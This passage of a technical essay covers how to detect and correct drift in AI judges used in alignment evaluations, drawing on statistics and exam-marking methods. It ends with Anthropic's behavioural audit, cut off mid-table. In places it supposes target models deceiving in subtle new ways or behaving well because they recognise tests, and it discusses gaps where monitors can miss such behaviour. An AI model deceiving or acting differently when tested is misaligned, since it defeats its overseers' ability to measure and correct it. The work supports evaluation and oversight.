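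$$J_1(\text{new})-J_0(\text{old})=\big[J_1(\text{new})-J_1(\text{old})\big]+\big[J_1(\text{old})-J_0(\text{old})\big]$$

Here "old" and "new" stand for the responses of last year's and this year's target models. The published scores give only the left-hand side. Scoring the old responses again with the current judge gives the second bracket, which is the judge's share of the change. Suppose the average misbehaviour rating rises from 2.0 to 2.6 on a scale of 1 to 10, and the current judge gives the old responses an average of 2.5. The judge then accounts for 0.5 of the rise and the target model for 0.1.

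### How often does an unchanged judge disagree with itself?

A judge may score the same response differently on two runs, so evaluators need to measure this noise before they look for drift. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini compare the same two answers 50 times for each of 29 questions. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the judge's own majority verdict on that question. The rate for the median question was only 4% to 6%, depending on the judge, but 28% of questions had rates above 20%.

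The conditions were difficult because Yagubyan chose answers of similar quality and randomised their order. Some of the flips therefore come from a preference for whichever answer appears first. Setting the temperature (the amount of randomness in the judge's output) to zero lowered the flip rates to 2.8% and 7.9%.

Newer judges are also inconsistent at zero temperature. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, ran four judges ten times each on stored answers. The share of verdicts that differed between two runs was 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and up to 9.7% for the least consistent judge. This measure gives higher numbers than Yagubyan's, because a judge that departs from its majority verdict 10% of the time gives different verdicts in 18% of pairs of runs. The noise also differed between two successive versions of Claude Sonnet, so evaluators have to measure it again for each new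 judge.

A verdict on one anchor response needs more repeats than an average over many anchors, because random errors partly cancel in the average. In Yagubyan's data, the majority of three runs matched the 50-run verdict with 90% probability, and it took 11 runs to reach 95%. The less stable half of the questions needed 15 runs to reach even 90%. So a changed verdict on one anchor response means little until each judge has scored it about 11 times, and sometimes more. Ayyagari recommends at least five runs. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, about 5% of individual verdicts differed between runs, but the same models made up the top three and the top five every time.

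A difference between the old and new judges' average scores counts as drift only if it is larger than the differences between runs of the old judge, regardless of the number of repeats. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, uses a similar check on target models, called a null test, which compares two samples from one unchanged model and should find no difference. Kaplan also fine-tuned models on known proportions of harmful advice to see how small a change the test could detect. To test a judge in the same way, an evaluator could score the anchors twice with the same prompt and then once with a deliberately stricter one.

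### How many anchor responses are enough?

Both judges score the same anchors, so an evaluator can subtract one score from the other for each response. This removes the differences between mild and severe transcripts, which would otherwise hide a small shift. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a formula for comparing two target models on the same questions, and it works equally well for two judges. To have an 80% chance of detecting an average shift of $\delta$ with a 5% false-alarm rate, the number of anchors must be at least

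$$n=7.85\cdot\frac{\omega^2+\sigma_0^2/K_0+\sigma_1^2/K_1}{\delta^2}$$

Here $\omega$ is the SD of the real shift across responses, $\sigma_0$ and $\sigma_1$ are the SDs of each judge's repeated scores for the same response, and $K_0$ and $K_1$ are the numbers of repeats.

Suppose repeated scores have an SD of 0.6 points on a ten-point scale, as Yagubyan found, and the real shift has an SD of 0.8 points.

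| Average shift to detect | Anchors, one score per judge | Anchors, five scores per judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 43 | 25 |
| 0.3 points | 119 | 69 |
| 0.2 points | 267 | 154 |
| 0.1 points | 1,068 | 616 |

Detecting a shift of 0.3 points takes 119 anchors and 238 judge calls if each judge scores each anchor once, or 69 anchors and 690 calls if each judge scores each anchor five times. Adding anchors takes fewer calls than repeating scores, so it is the better choice unless suitable transcripts are scarce. Without pairing, if each judge scored its own random sample of transcripts and the scores had an SD of 2.5 points, detecting the same shift would take about 1,100 transcripts per judge.

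An evaluator who tests ten behaviours separately also has to allow for ten chances of a false alarm. Lowering the false-alarm rate to 0.5% per behaviour raises the number of anchors needed for each behaviour from 119 to 202.

The number of anchors needed depends most on $\omega$, which is unknown until the new judge has scored some items. The error margins that Zhang and Yang report for their 48 anchors imply that the shift between Qwen versions varied with an SD of about 0.6 times the SD of the scores. With that much variation, 32 anchors would be enough to detect an average shift of 0.3 score SDs. Between the Gemma versions, whose rankings of the proposals differed much more, the shift's SD was about 1.05 score SDs, and detecting the same average shift would take 96 anchors. A pilot with a few dozen anchors can provide a first estimate of $\omega$.

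### Monitoring a judge that may change without notice

A single comparison is enough when evaluators know they are replacing the judge. But a company can change a hosted model without announcing it, so a team that scores responses every day has to keep checking. Repeating an ordinary significance test doesn't work, because a test with a 5% error rate has a new chance of raising a false alarm each time. Farran (2026) points out in *When Your Model Stops Working* that a repeated test will eventually raise one even if nothing has changed.

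Yitao Li's *Who Drifted* combines two monitors to avoid this problem. The main monitor checks the target model's new responses. A cheap judge scores all of them, and a stronger judge scores a random 30% to correct errors in the cheap judge's scores. For each combination of topic and criterion, the monitor tests whether quality has fallen more than 0.05 below its earlier average, on a scale from 0 to 1. It treats the stronger judge as correct, so if that judge becomes harsher, it can set off the alarm even when the target model hasn't gotten worse.

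The second monitor checks the strong judge. After every five new responses, the judge scores one of 200 human-labelled anchor responses, chosen at random. If *y* is the judge's score and *h* is the human label, both from 0 to 1, the gap is

$$g=\frac{y-h+1}{2}$$

A gap of 0.5 means that the judge's score matches the human label, and a lower gap means that the judge's score is below the label. Before monitoring starts, Li averages the gap over all the anchors to get a baseline, $q_0$. The method works even if the judge's scores differ from people's. If the judge has always scored 0.1 higher than people do, the baseline is 0.55, and only a departure from 0.55 counts as drift.

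To decide when a departure is large enough, Li uses an e-process, which is easiest to understand as a record of a gambler's money. Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022), in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*, explain the method in these terms. The gambler starts with $1 and bets before each anchor score that the judge has become harsher. The result multiplies the gambler's money by

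$$e_i=1+\lambda_i\,(q_0-g_i)$$

The bet, $\lambda_i$, may depend only on earlier gaps, and a cap on it keeps the money from going below zero. With a baseline of $q_0 = 0.5$ and a bet of $\lambda_i = 2$, a gap of 0.4 multiplies the money by 1.2 and a gap of 0.55 multiplies it by 0.9. If the judge hasn't changed, the gaps average $q_0$ and the multiplier averages 1, so the game is fair. If the judge has become harsher, the money tends to grow. A second gambler bets on the judge having become more lenient.

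In a fair game that starts with $1, the chance of ever reaching $100 is at most 1%. If it were 2%, a gambler who stopped at $100 would end up with at least $2 on average, which is impossible in a fair game. This limit, called Ville's inequality, holds however long the game lasts, so a team can check the total after every bet without adding to the risk of a false alarm. For responses scored on five criteria, Li needs ten gamblers, one for each direction on each criterion. If the alarm goes off when any of them reaches $100, the chance of ever having a false alarm is at most 10%.

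The drawback is a slower alarm. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) notes that the usual threshold can be higher than necessary, and that a team can use a lower one if it decides in advance when monitoring will end.

The two alarms lead to one of three verdicts:

- If neither goes off, nothing has changed.
- If the anchor alarm goes off, the judge has changed, unless the main alarm came more than *W* responses earlier.
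- If the main alarm goes off and the anchor alarm doesn't follow within *W* responses, the target model has changed.

The waiting period *W* allows time for a change in the judge to show up in the anchors' scores. A change in the target model can't affect the anchors, so the chance of wrongly concluding that the judge has changed stays below 10% however long the team waits.

### How well did the two monitors work?

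Li tested the method on chatbot answers from the HelpSteer2 dataset and on summaries of Reddit posts, both with human ratings. Each condition had 60 runs of 1,200 responses, with a change after the first 300 responses in each run. One judge change replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash, which was slightly more lenient. Another kept Gemini 3.1 Pro but gave it a stricter prompt, and a third artificially lowered its scores by 0.25.

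The table compares the e-process with two older methods on the chatbot answers. One is a significance test repeated after every anchor score. The other is Page–Hinkley, a classical change-detection method, which Li tuned on 60 streams without drift. Each cell gives the share of runs in which the method detected the change and the median delay, measured in new responses.

| Method | False alarms without any change | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Stricter prompt | Artificial shift |
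|---|---|---|---|---|
| E-process | 3% | 97%, 498 | 97%, 370 | 97%, 120 |
| Repeated significance test | 75% | 73%, 130 | 73%, 138 | 73%, 40 |
| Page–Hinkley | 8% | 8%, 555 | 65%, 530 | 100%, 295 |

In 16 of 60 runs, the repeated test raised the alarm before anything had changed, so its apparent speed is misleading. The judge scores one anchor for every five responses, and the e-process needed about 24 anchor scores to detect the artificial shift and about 100 to detect the switch to Gemini 3.5 Flash. That switch moved the average score on each criterion by 0.07 or less. On the summaries, the e-process detected it in 83% of runs and detected the other two changes in every run.

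Detecting a change was easier than attributing it correctly. The stricter prompt lowered the scores of new responses too, so the main alarm sometimes went off first. In 120 runs on the chatbot answers, Li's rule wrongly attributed the change to the target model 29 times with a waiting period of 50 responses and 10 times with one of 300. On the summaries, the longer waiting period reduced these errors from five to none.

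In half of these runs, the target model had also become worse, and Li still counts "judge" as the correct verdict. A team that stopped at that verdict would miss the decline, so after an alarm about the judge, it still has to compare the old and new target models under a single judge. The compatibility test from the previous section can help the team decide what to do about the new judge.

With only 50 anchors and only one anchor score per 20 responses, the rule wrongly attributed the artificial shift to the target model in 48 of 60 runs on the chatbot answers and 58 of 60 on the summaries. Even the full set-up missed some real declines. When only the target model had become worse, the full set-up reported the decline in 41 of 60 runs on the chatbot answers and 56 of 60 on the summaries.

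The switch to Gemini 3.5 Flash never led to a false verdict against the target model, but this is weak evidence for the method because the main monitor detects only falling scores and the new judge was more lenient.

Li also collected each judge's scores once and replayed them, so an unchanged judge always gave an anchor the same score. With a live judge, a baseline from a single pass would be slightly wrong, and that error would count as drift in the e-process. Over a long enough period, this could cause a false alarm even if the judge never changed. Averaging several passes would reduce the error.

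### What a fixed set of anchors misses

A shift in the anchors' scores means that the judge has changed, but the judge may also change only on kinds of response that the anchors don't include, which would leave their scores the same. The anchors are most likely to lack behaviour that is new to recent models, because they have to come from earlier ones.

Suppose a fifth of a new model's transcripts contain a form of deception that no older model used, and the new judge rates these transcripts two points higher for misbehaviour than the old judge would have. The average rating rises by 0.4 points while the anchors' ratings stay the same, so under Li's rule this would count as a change in the model.

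Adding a few examples of a new behaviour to a large anchor set doesn't help much if the evaluator looks only at the average. If 10 of 200 anchors contain the new behaviour, a two-point shift on those ten moves the overall average by 0.1, and detecting a change that small takes about a thousand anchors. The shift would be clear if the evaluator analysed the ten anchors separately. Li's anchor monitor pools all topics, which Li acknowledges makes it less sensitive to a change in only one of them. For an alignment evaluation, it makes sense to group anchors by behaviour and by the model generation that produced them.

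While the old judge is still available, both judges can score a sample of the new model's transcripts. The difference, $J_1(\text{new})-J_0(\text{new})$, gives a second, more direct estimate of the judge's effect. In the deception example, this estimate would be 0.4 points, compared with zero on the anchors, which would show that the anchors no longer represent what the judge has to score. Evaluators can then add the sampled transcripts, with the old judge's scores, to the anchor set.

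Even this check fails if both judges have the same blind spot. Kaplan argues that a fixed judge's biases cancel when it scores a model before and after a change, unless the judge can't detect any of the change. People therefore still need to label some of the new model's transcripts, as they do when evaluators keep an old judge.

Anchors can also become unrepresentative if a new judge has seen them in training. In Zhang and Yang's experiment, the newer Qwen could identify 29% of the research proposals by title, and the older version 12%. The gap between the two versions' scores was 0.155 SDs larger on recognised proposals. Those proposals were also older and better than the rest, so familiarity may not be the cause. But a judge that had learned the human labels could match them on the anchors and be less accurate elsewhere, which is a reason to keep the labels private.

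### Wrong and outdated human labels

Some human labels will be wrong. Land and Bikel cite research that found labelling errors throughout widely used test sets, and other work in which people gave too little weight to factual accuracy when stating their preferences.

These errors do little harm when an evaluator only needs to know whether the judge has changed, because the same wrong label is part of both the baseline and every later gap. If both judges score every anchor, the labels cancel, and the change in the average gap is half the change in the judge's average score. An evaluator can therefore detect drift with unlabelled anchors. Labels make Li's monitor less noisy, since it draws anchors one at a time and gaps usually vary less than raw scores.

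Labels matter more for deciding whether the new judge is better. Suppose people overlooked a lie in a transcript and gave it a misbehaviour rating of 2. The old judge also gave it a 2, but the new judge detects the lie and gives it a 7. The monitor correctly registers a change, but an evaluator who trusts the human label will conclude that the judge has become worse. People should review the anchors on which the two judges differ most, without knowing which judge gave which score. They should also review some on which the judges agree, because otherwise they will miss errors that both judges make.

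A label can also be right by an outdated standard. For example, raters may once have approved of a model that refused all questions about medication, while a later rubric counts such refusals as unhelpful. A judge that follows the new rubric will rightly disagree with the old labels. To tell a labelling error from a change of standard, people can relabel a sample of anchors under both rubrics. If their labels under the old rubric differ from the original ones, the originals were probably wrong or the raters inconsistent. If their labels differ between the two rubrics, the standard has changed.

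Li recommends periodically relabelling the anchors and calculating a new baseline. But each new baseline includes any drift that was too small to detect, and these small changes can add up over the years, as they do in a chain of yearly exams. Evaluators who keep the original labels and scores can compare the current judge with the first one as well as with last year's.

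## Can an old judge's scores be converted to a new judge's scale?

Once evaluators know that a new judge scores differently from the old one, they can either convert the old scores to the new judge's scale or have the new judge rescore the stored transcripts. Exam boards have long experience with this problem, because the people who mark essays also change from year to year.

### Re-marking old scripts

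In trend scoring, this year's markers re-mark a sample of last year's scripts, called anchor responses, mixed in with the new ones. Donoghue and Sgammato (2025, *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift*) point out that the same method works when one automated scoring engine replaces another.

*Equating a Mixed-Format Test With and Without Constructed-Response Anchor Items* (Liao, Wang and Cao, 2019) studied a licensing test for new educators in which written answers made up 30% of about 114 marks. When the testing company reused two forms of the test, the new markers also re-marked about 500 old scripts for each form. On form A, the average fell from 85.2 for the sampled old candidates to 83.8 for the new ones. The new markers gave the old scripts 0.84 marks less on average than the original markers had, so stricter marking explains more than half of the drop. On form B, the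 new markers were 0.72 marks more lenient, which explains almost half of a 1.7-mark rise.

The company treats an error of more than half a mark as large. Without re-marking, the typical error was 0.91 marks on form A and 0.75 on form B. Linking the two groups through the multiple-choice questions alone was no better overall. Having one person instead of two re-mark each answer saved money and kept the error between 0.27 and 0.41 marks.

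The choice of anchor transcripts can make a judge seem to have drifted when it hasn't. Suppose a judge flags 10% of transcripts for deception, and a second run flags 80% of those and about 2% of the rest. Its overall rate stays at 10%. But if an evaluator picks 50 flagged and 50 unflagged transcripts as anchors, the second run will flag only 41 of the 100. The judge seems to have become more lenient, but it hasn't changed, and the drop occurs because some of the original flags were flukes.

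Donoghue and Sgammato found in simulations that ordinary significance tests produce far too many false alarms when scripts are chosen in this way. When they instead compared the new scores with a second set of scores from the original markers, separately for each original score, false alarms averaged about 2% or less. Another option is to weight the scripts back to their original proportions, which corrects the estimated shift but not necessarily its margin of error, according to *Investigating Constructed-Response Scoring Over Time* (2022). Alignment evaluators are especially likely to need one of these methods, because misbehaviour is rare and they have to oversample it.

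### Severity as a term in a model

The many-facet Rasch model extends the Rasch model to scores that depend on a marker. If $P_{njdk}$ is the chance that judge *j* gives response *n* a score of *k* on criterion *d*, then

$$\ln\frac{P_{njdk}}{P_{njd(k-1)}}=\theta_n-\alpha_j-\delta_d-\tau_k$$

Here $\theta_n$ is the quality of the response, $\alpha_j$ is the judge's severity, $\delta_d$ is the difficulty of the criterion, and $\tau_k$ is the difficulty of moving up from *k* − 1 to *k*. Suppose a response is equally likely to get a 3 or a 4 from the old judge. If the new judge is more severe by 0.5, the chance of the 4 falls from 50% to 38%. If the chance was 95%, it falls only to 92%, so a constant change in severity can move scores by different amounts. (On a misbehaviour scale, where high scores are bad, a harsh judge has a negative severity.)

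Once both judges have scored the same anchor responses, an analyst can estimate each judge's severity and adjust for the difference. This works if the new judge is harsher or more lenient by the same amount on every response, measured on the log-odds scale. The single term $\alpha_j$ can't represent a judge that weights deception and harm differently from its predecessor, uses a narrower range of scores, or favours one developer's models. An analyst can add a separate severity for each criterion or developer, but estimating each one requires enough anchors for that criterion or developer.

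Human markers' strictness doesn't always shift equally for all candidates either. In the licensing test, the new markers for form A were stricter mainly with average candidates, and those for form B were more lenient mainly with weak ones.

### An audit of twelve essay judges

Sunkavalli's *LLM Judges as Raters* applied these methods to language models. Twelve judges from four providers scored 977 Portuguese practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam, and eleven of those judges also scored 1,400 English essays. Each judge scored each essay at least three times. The Portuguese essays had human scores from 0 to 1,000. Sunkavalli registered the hypotheses and main analyses before collecting any data.

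On the Portuguese essays, the judges' average scores differed by up to 219 points. Llama 3.3 70B averaged 30 points above the human scores, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 189 points below them. Yet the judges' correlations with the human scores all lay between .47 and .56. A correlation doesn't change when a judge takes the same number of points off every essay, so a team that chose its judge by correlation would have missed the largest difference between them. On the English essays, the most lenient and most severe judges differed by 15% to 33% of the score range, while two trained human markers differed by about 1%.

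Each of the five version changes moved the Portuguese scores by more than chance would explain:

| Old and new judge | Change in average score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

If both versions score the same 20 essays, a paired significance test has at least an 86% chance of detecting each of the four larger shifts. Detecting the 19-point shift takes about 100 essays.

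Several of the registered predictions failed. Sunkavalli expected that correcting for severity would change which judges agreed best with people. Sixteen pairs of judges swapped places, but the largest swap was 0.029 on the agreement scale, and random corrections could produce swaps of up to 0.107. The test could therefore have missed small effects. Sunkavalli also predicted "silent drift", in which a new version of a judge changes in severity while its agreement with people stays the same. In four of the five version changes, agreement changed too. Averaging three scores from one judge also failed to match the accuracy of a second human marker on three of the four sets of English essays.

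The audit leaves open whether judges are more prone than people to halo, the tendency for a general impression to colour every sub-score. The registered comparison suggested they might be, but it used different essays and rubrics for judges and people. When both scored the same essays on the same traits, no judge showed more halo than the more halo-prone of the two human markers. Scoring each criterion in a separate call roughly halved the halo, which may be useful for alignment judges that rate many behaviours in a single reply.

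### What calibration repaired

After the registered analyses, Sunkavalli tested how well human-scored anchor essays could correct the judges' scores. The table shows the typical error on other Portuguese essays, averaged over the judges.

| Correction | Anchor essays | Typical error, in points |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 191 |
| Add a constant | 10 | 167 |
| Add a constant | 30 | 162 |
| Add a constant | 100 | 160 |
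| Straight line | 100 | 154 |
| Equipercentile | 100 | 178 |

Thirty essays were enough to get nearly all the benefit of adding a constant. The equipercentile curve did worse than the constant because it fit chance patterns in the anchors.

As with the research proposals, averages were easier to correct than individual scores. If a school had switched from Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6, its students' average would have appeared to fall by 133 points. Calibrating each version on 100 human-scored essays reduced the false decline to 0.1 points on average and to within 13 points in 95% of attempts.

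Pass/fail decisions on individual essays remained poor after correction. With a pass mark of 600, the uncorrected Nova Lite failed 56% of all essays despite passing human scores. Adding a constant cut these false fails to 10% but raised false passes from 1% to 16%, so the judge still misclassified about a quarter of the essays. Much of the remaining error comes from judges disagreeing about particular essays, which a constant cannot correct. These disagreements accounted for 14.3% of all variation in scores, compared with 16.7% for severity. Some of the error may also come from the human scores, which were taken from websites that mark practice essays.

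The right constant can also depend on the quality of the essay. On two of the four English sets, all the judges were harsher on strong essays than on weak ones, relative to people. The third set showed no such pattern, and the fourth mostly showed the reverse. Changing only the rubric, from five sub-scores to one overall score, shifted some judges' severity by as much as 0.79 standard deviations. A correction estimated for one behaviour or rubric may therefore be wrong for another.

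### When judges use the scale differently

The graded response model, a form of IRT for rating scales, allows for more than severity. In Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, the chance that a response of quality $\theta_j$ gets a score of at least *k* is

$$P(Y_{pj}\ge k)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-a_p(\theta_j-b_{p,k})}}$$

Each version *p* of the judge's prompt has its own discrimination $a_p$ and its own threshold $b_{p,k}$ for every score, while the quality of the response is the same for all versions.

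An evaluator could use the same formula with *p* standing for the old or new judge. Suppose the old judge's thresholds for scores of at least 2, 3 and 4 are −1, 0 and 1, and the new judge's are −1, 0.5 and 2. The new judge is equally strict at the bottom of the scale but one unit stricter at the top. A single severity term would average the differences to 0.5 and be wrong at both ends. But estimating each threshold separately requires anchors at every score level, and the threshold for a 2 can't be estimated for a judge that never gives a 1.

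Choi and colleagues used the model to diagnose problems with judges instead of converting their scores. They gave seven judges their original prompts and three slightly altered versions, with typos, extra line breaks or synonyms. Before comparing the judges with people, they applied two checks. The spread of quality within each score had to vary by no more than 10% between prompts, and at least 70% of the variation in estimated quality had to reflect real differences instead of estimation error. No judge passed both checks on every criterion. GPT-4o passed on three of four criteria for summaries but failed on coherence. For the naturalness of dialogue, detailed instructions and step-by-step reasoning cut its variation between prompts from 28% to 1%. If a few typos can change how a judge uses its scale, there is no stable scale to convert, so evaluators should fix the prompt before trying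 to convert scores.

Choi and colleagues found two kinds of disagreement between judges and people. On the text tasks, a judge's estimates of quality generally rose with the human scores, but at a different rate. The researchers suggest that rescaling may partly correct this scale mismatch. On some image tasks, the judges' estimates stayed flat or fell as human scores rose. The judges were probably assessing something other than what people had in mind, which rescaling can't fix. The researchers didn't test either claim by converting scores, but the distinction may help explain why a straight-line conversion can fail, as it did for the research proposals.

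### Correcting yes/no flags

Many alignment evaluations report the share of transcripts that a judge flags. Two numbers describe such a judge's errors. Its sensitivity $q_1$ is the share of truly bad transcripts that it flags, and its specificity $q_0$ is the share of good transcripts that it leaves alone. If the true rate of bad transcripts is *r*, the judge correctly flags a share $r q_1$ of all transcripts and wrongly flags a share $(1-r)(1-q_0)$. The reported rate is the sum:

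$$p=r\,q_1+(1-r)(1-q_0)$$

Solving for *r* gives

$$r=\frac{p+q_0-1}{q_0+q_1-1}$$

Suppose 50 of 1,000 transcripts are bad, a true rate of 5%. Two judges score all of them.

| | Old judge | New judge |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | .90 | .95 |
| Specificity | .98 | .93 |
| Bad transcripts flagged, on average | 45 of 50 | 47.5 of 50 |
| Good transcripts flagged, on average | 19 of 950 | 66.5 of 950 |
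| Reported rate | 6.4% | 11.4% |
| Corrected rate | (.064 − .02)/.88 = 5% | (.114 − .07)/.88 = 5% |

Misbehaviour seems to have almost doubled only because the new judge raises more false alarms. After the correction, both rates are estimates of what people would have found, so they are comparable. The evaluator doesn't need access to the old judge, as long as they kept its verdicts on human-labelled transcripts.

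Epidemiologists have used this formula since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to language models used as judges. For six chatbots on Chatbot Arena, the formula brought the win rates based on GPT-4.1-mini's judgments closer to those from human votes. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives an equivalent version for failure rates, with the condition that the judge must do better than random guessing. For a judge that guesses, $q_0+q_1-1$ is zero, so the formula would divide by zero.

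### The uncertainty in the error rates

Evaluators have to estimate sensitivity and specificity from labelled transcripts, and those estimates have errors too. With *n* test transcripts, $m_1$ labelled bad ones and $m_0$ labelled good ones, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

$$\frac{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n}+(1-r)^2\,\dfrac{q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0}+r^2\,\dfrac{q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1}}{(q_0+q_1-1)^2}$$

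With 1,000 test transcripts and 100 labelled transcripts of each kind, the 95% margin of error is about 3.4 percentage points for the old judge's 5% and 5.8 for the new judge's. If the judges' error rates were known exactly, the margins would be 1.7 and 2.2 points.

Most of the extra uncertainty comes from specificity, because 95% of the transcripts are good and a small error in the false-alarm rate affects all of those. Lee and colleagues therefore derive a rule for dividing the labels between good and bad transcripts. For the old judge, the rule assigns about 173 of 200 labels to the good ones and 27 to the bad ones, which narrows the margin from 3.4 points to 2.9.

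In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.4 judged whether points from different reviews of a paper were similar. On labelled pairs, it correctly classified 61 of 70 similar pairs (sensitivity) and 91 of 94 dissimilar pairs (specificity). If it then judged 5% of new pairs to be similar, the rate corrected for these errors would be about 2%. With two more false positives among the 94 dissimilar pairs, the corrected rate would be below zero. The researchers allowed for this uncertainty by repeatedly redrawing the error rates at random and recalculating the result.

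### New labels or stored labels?

Prediction-powered inference is another way to combine a few human labels with many judge verdicts. People label a random sample of the target model's transcripts, and the judge scores both the sample and everything else. In a refined version called PPI++, the estimate is

$$\hat r=h+\lambda\,(p_{\text{all}}-p_{\text{sample}})$$

Here *h* is the rate of misbehaviour that people find in the sample, and the two *p*s are the judge's rates for all the transcripts and for the sample. Suppose people find misbehaviour in 5% of a sample of 200, while the new judge flags 12% of the sample but 11.4% of all transcripts. The sample probably contains slightly more misbehaviour than the full set, so the estimate should be a little below 5%. The weight $\lambda$ depends on how informative the judge is. In this example the best value is about 0.41, which gives an estimate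 of 4.8%.

The table shows the 95% margins for a true rate of 5% with 200 randomly chosen labels and an unlimited number of judged transcripts.

| Method | Old judge | New judge |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 3.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Error-rate correction | 2.4 points | 4.0 points |
| PPI++ | 1.9 points | 2.4 points |

With the new judge, the error-rate correction does worse than ignoring the judge. This also happened on Chatbot Arena, where Lee and colleagues tested seven judges and found none for which the corrected estimate was more precise than the human labels alone. On AlpacaEval, the corrected estimate was more precise with GPT-4.1-mini. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) also compares both methods, and PPI++ was more precise.

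The advantage disappears when evaluators reuse old labels. Suppose the 200 labels come from last year's model, which misbehaved 5% of the time, and this year's model misbehaves 10% of the time. The new judge flags 11.4% of last year's transcripts and 15.8% of this year's. The error-rate correction gives the correct rate, (.158 − .07)/.88 = 10%. PPI++ starts from last year's 5% and gives 5 + 0.41 × (15.8 − 11.4) = 6.8%. So PPI++ suits teams that label a new random sample for every model, and the error-rate correction suits teams that reuse stored anchor responses. Other versions of prediction-powered inference let evaluators choose what to label as results come in. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) presents one for ranking models.

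### When error rates depend on the target model

Using stored labels for a new model assumes that the judge makes the same errors on the new model's transcripts as on the old model's. Fiedler (2026) tested this assumption in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, using Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on exam questions with known answers. The table shows Gemma's lead over Qwen in percentage points, with Mistral Large as the judge.

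| Estimate | Maths | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Judge's raw verdicts | −4.6 | −12.7 |
| Corrected, same error rates for both models | −8.9 | −33.0 |
| Corrected, separate error rates | −3.7 | −0.2 |
| PPI++, separate labels | −0.9 | +14.9 |

In biology, the correction made a wrong conclusion much worse. Youden's J, $q_0+q_1-1$, measures how well a judge tells right answers from wrong ones. It was .38 for Qwen's answers but only .09 for Gemma's, so the judge was almost guessing about Gemma. Because the formula divides by J, it magnifies any mismatch between the models. Using separate error rates for the two models removed most of the bias, but the 95% range then ran from −64 to +53 points. PPI++ gave the right direction but still overestimated the lead.

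Fiedler recommends estimating J for each target model and checking whether the difference could be zero. This check gave a clear warning in biology but not in maths, where the shared correction still gave Qwen a confident lead when the models were practically level.

The correction also goes wrong if a new model's misbehaviour is harder to spot. Suppose the old judge's sensitivity drops from .90 to .60 on a new model's subtler deception, while its specificity stays at .98. If the new model deceives in 10% of transcripts, the judge flags 7.8%, and correcting that figure with the old error rates gives 6.6%, which is further from the truth.

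### Re-judging the archive

If the old transcripts still exist, evaluators can rescore them all with the new judge instead of estimating its scores. This works even when the two judges rank transcripts differently, in which case no conversion table could be right.

Rescoring old outputs with a new judge often costs little. Sunkavalli's 110,571 judge calls cost about $460, less than half a cent each, but the essays were short and the judges returned only scores. An archive of 10,000 agent transcripts, each 20,000 tokens long, would cost $1,000 to read once at $5 per million tokens, and the evaluator would have to pay again for the next judge. Calibrating on 200 anchor transcripts would cost about $20, plus the cost of any new human labels.

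A cheaper option for averages works like prediction-powered inference, with the new judge's scores in place of human labels. For each old model, the evaluator re-judges a random sample of transcripts and adds the average change in score to the old judge's average over all of that model's transcripts. If the change has a standard deviation of 1.2 points across transcripts, a sample of 400 gives a standard error of 0.06 points. Averaging only the new scores of those 400 transcripts would give a standard error of 0.13 points if those scores have a standard deviation of 2.5 points. The sample has to be random, so a hand-picked anchor set won't work.

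Re-judging is possible only if the evaluator saved everything the judge needs to see. For a Petri-style audit, that means the full conversation, including the system prompt, the tool calls and their invented results, and any of the target model's reasoning that the old judge could read. A win rate also requires the reference model's answers and the order in which the judge saw each pair. The old judge's individual scores, prompt and rubric are also worth keeping, because they are needed to work out how much of a revision came from the new judge. Sunkavalli saved every request and response word for word. The provider withdrew Claude Sonnet 4 partway through the study, after it had scored the Portuguese essays but before it had scored the English ones, so only its Portuguese scores could be compared with its successor's.

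Evaluators who have only a published average can't re-judge the old transcripts. If the average is a flag rate and the old judge's error rates are known, they can still use the error-rate correction. They can also apply an average shift from similar transcripts, but the result will have a wide margin of error.

Re-judging old transcripts doesn't update the scenarios that produced them. Suppose last year's model has a deception rate of 5% after re-judging, and this year's model gets 8% from the same judge on a revised set of scenarios. The rise could come from the model or from scenarios that tempt models more. The old transcripts don't show what last year's model would have done in the new scenarios. If it behaved well because it recognised the old ones as tests, a better judge will still find that it behaved well. To tell whether the model or the scenarios caused the rise, the evaluator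 has to run last year's model on the new scenarios or, if its developer has withdrawn it, compare the two models on anchor items that appeared in both versions.

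## How do published alignment evaluations handle these changes?

In 2026, Anthropic changed the scenarios, auditors, judge and scoring criteria of its automated behavioural audit. The company runs this audit on new Claude models and publishes the results in system cards, which are reports on each model's abilities and risks. At least ten of these cards appeared between February and November that year, so they show in some detail how one developer handles a changing test.

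The audit works much like Petri. Its auditor, which Anthropic calls the investigator, can rewind or restart, so one session may contain dozens of conversations. The judge scores each transcript on every measure, even irrelevant ones, so a conversation about personal finance also gets scores for political propaganda and harmful sexual content. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 therefore recommends using the scores mainly to compare models, as Anthropic also recommends for Petri.

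### A test that keeps growing

The audit nearly doubled in size in about half a year. The figures for Mythos Preview come from the third-party summary *Automated Behavioral Audit*, and those for Opus 4.8 come from its *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026). The last column leaves out measures of the models' welfare.

| Target model | Scenarios | Sessions per model | Measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview (spring 2026) | about 1,150 | 2,300 | about 30 |
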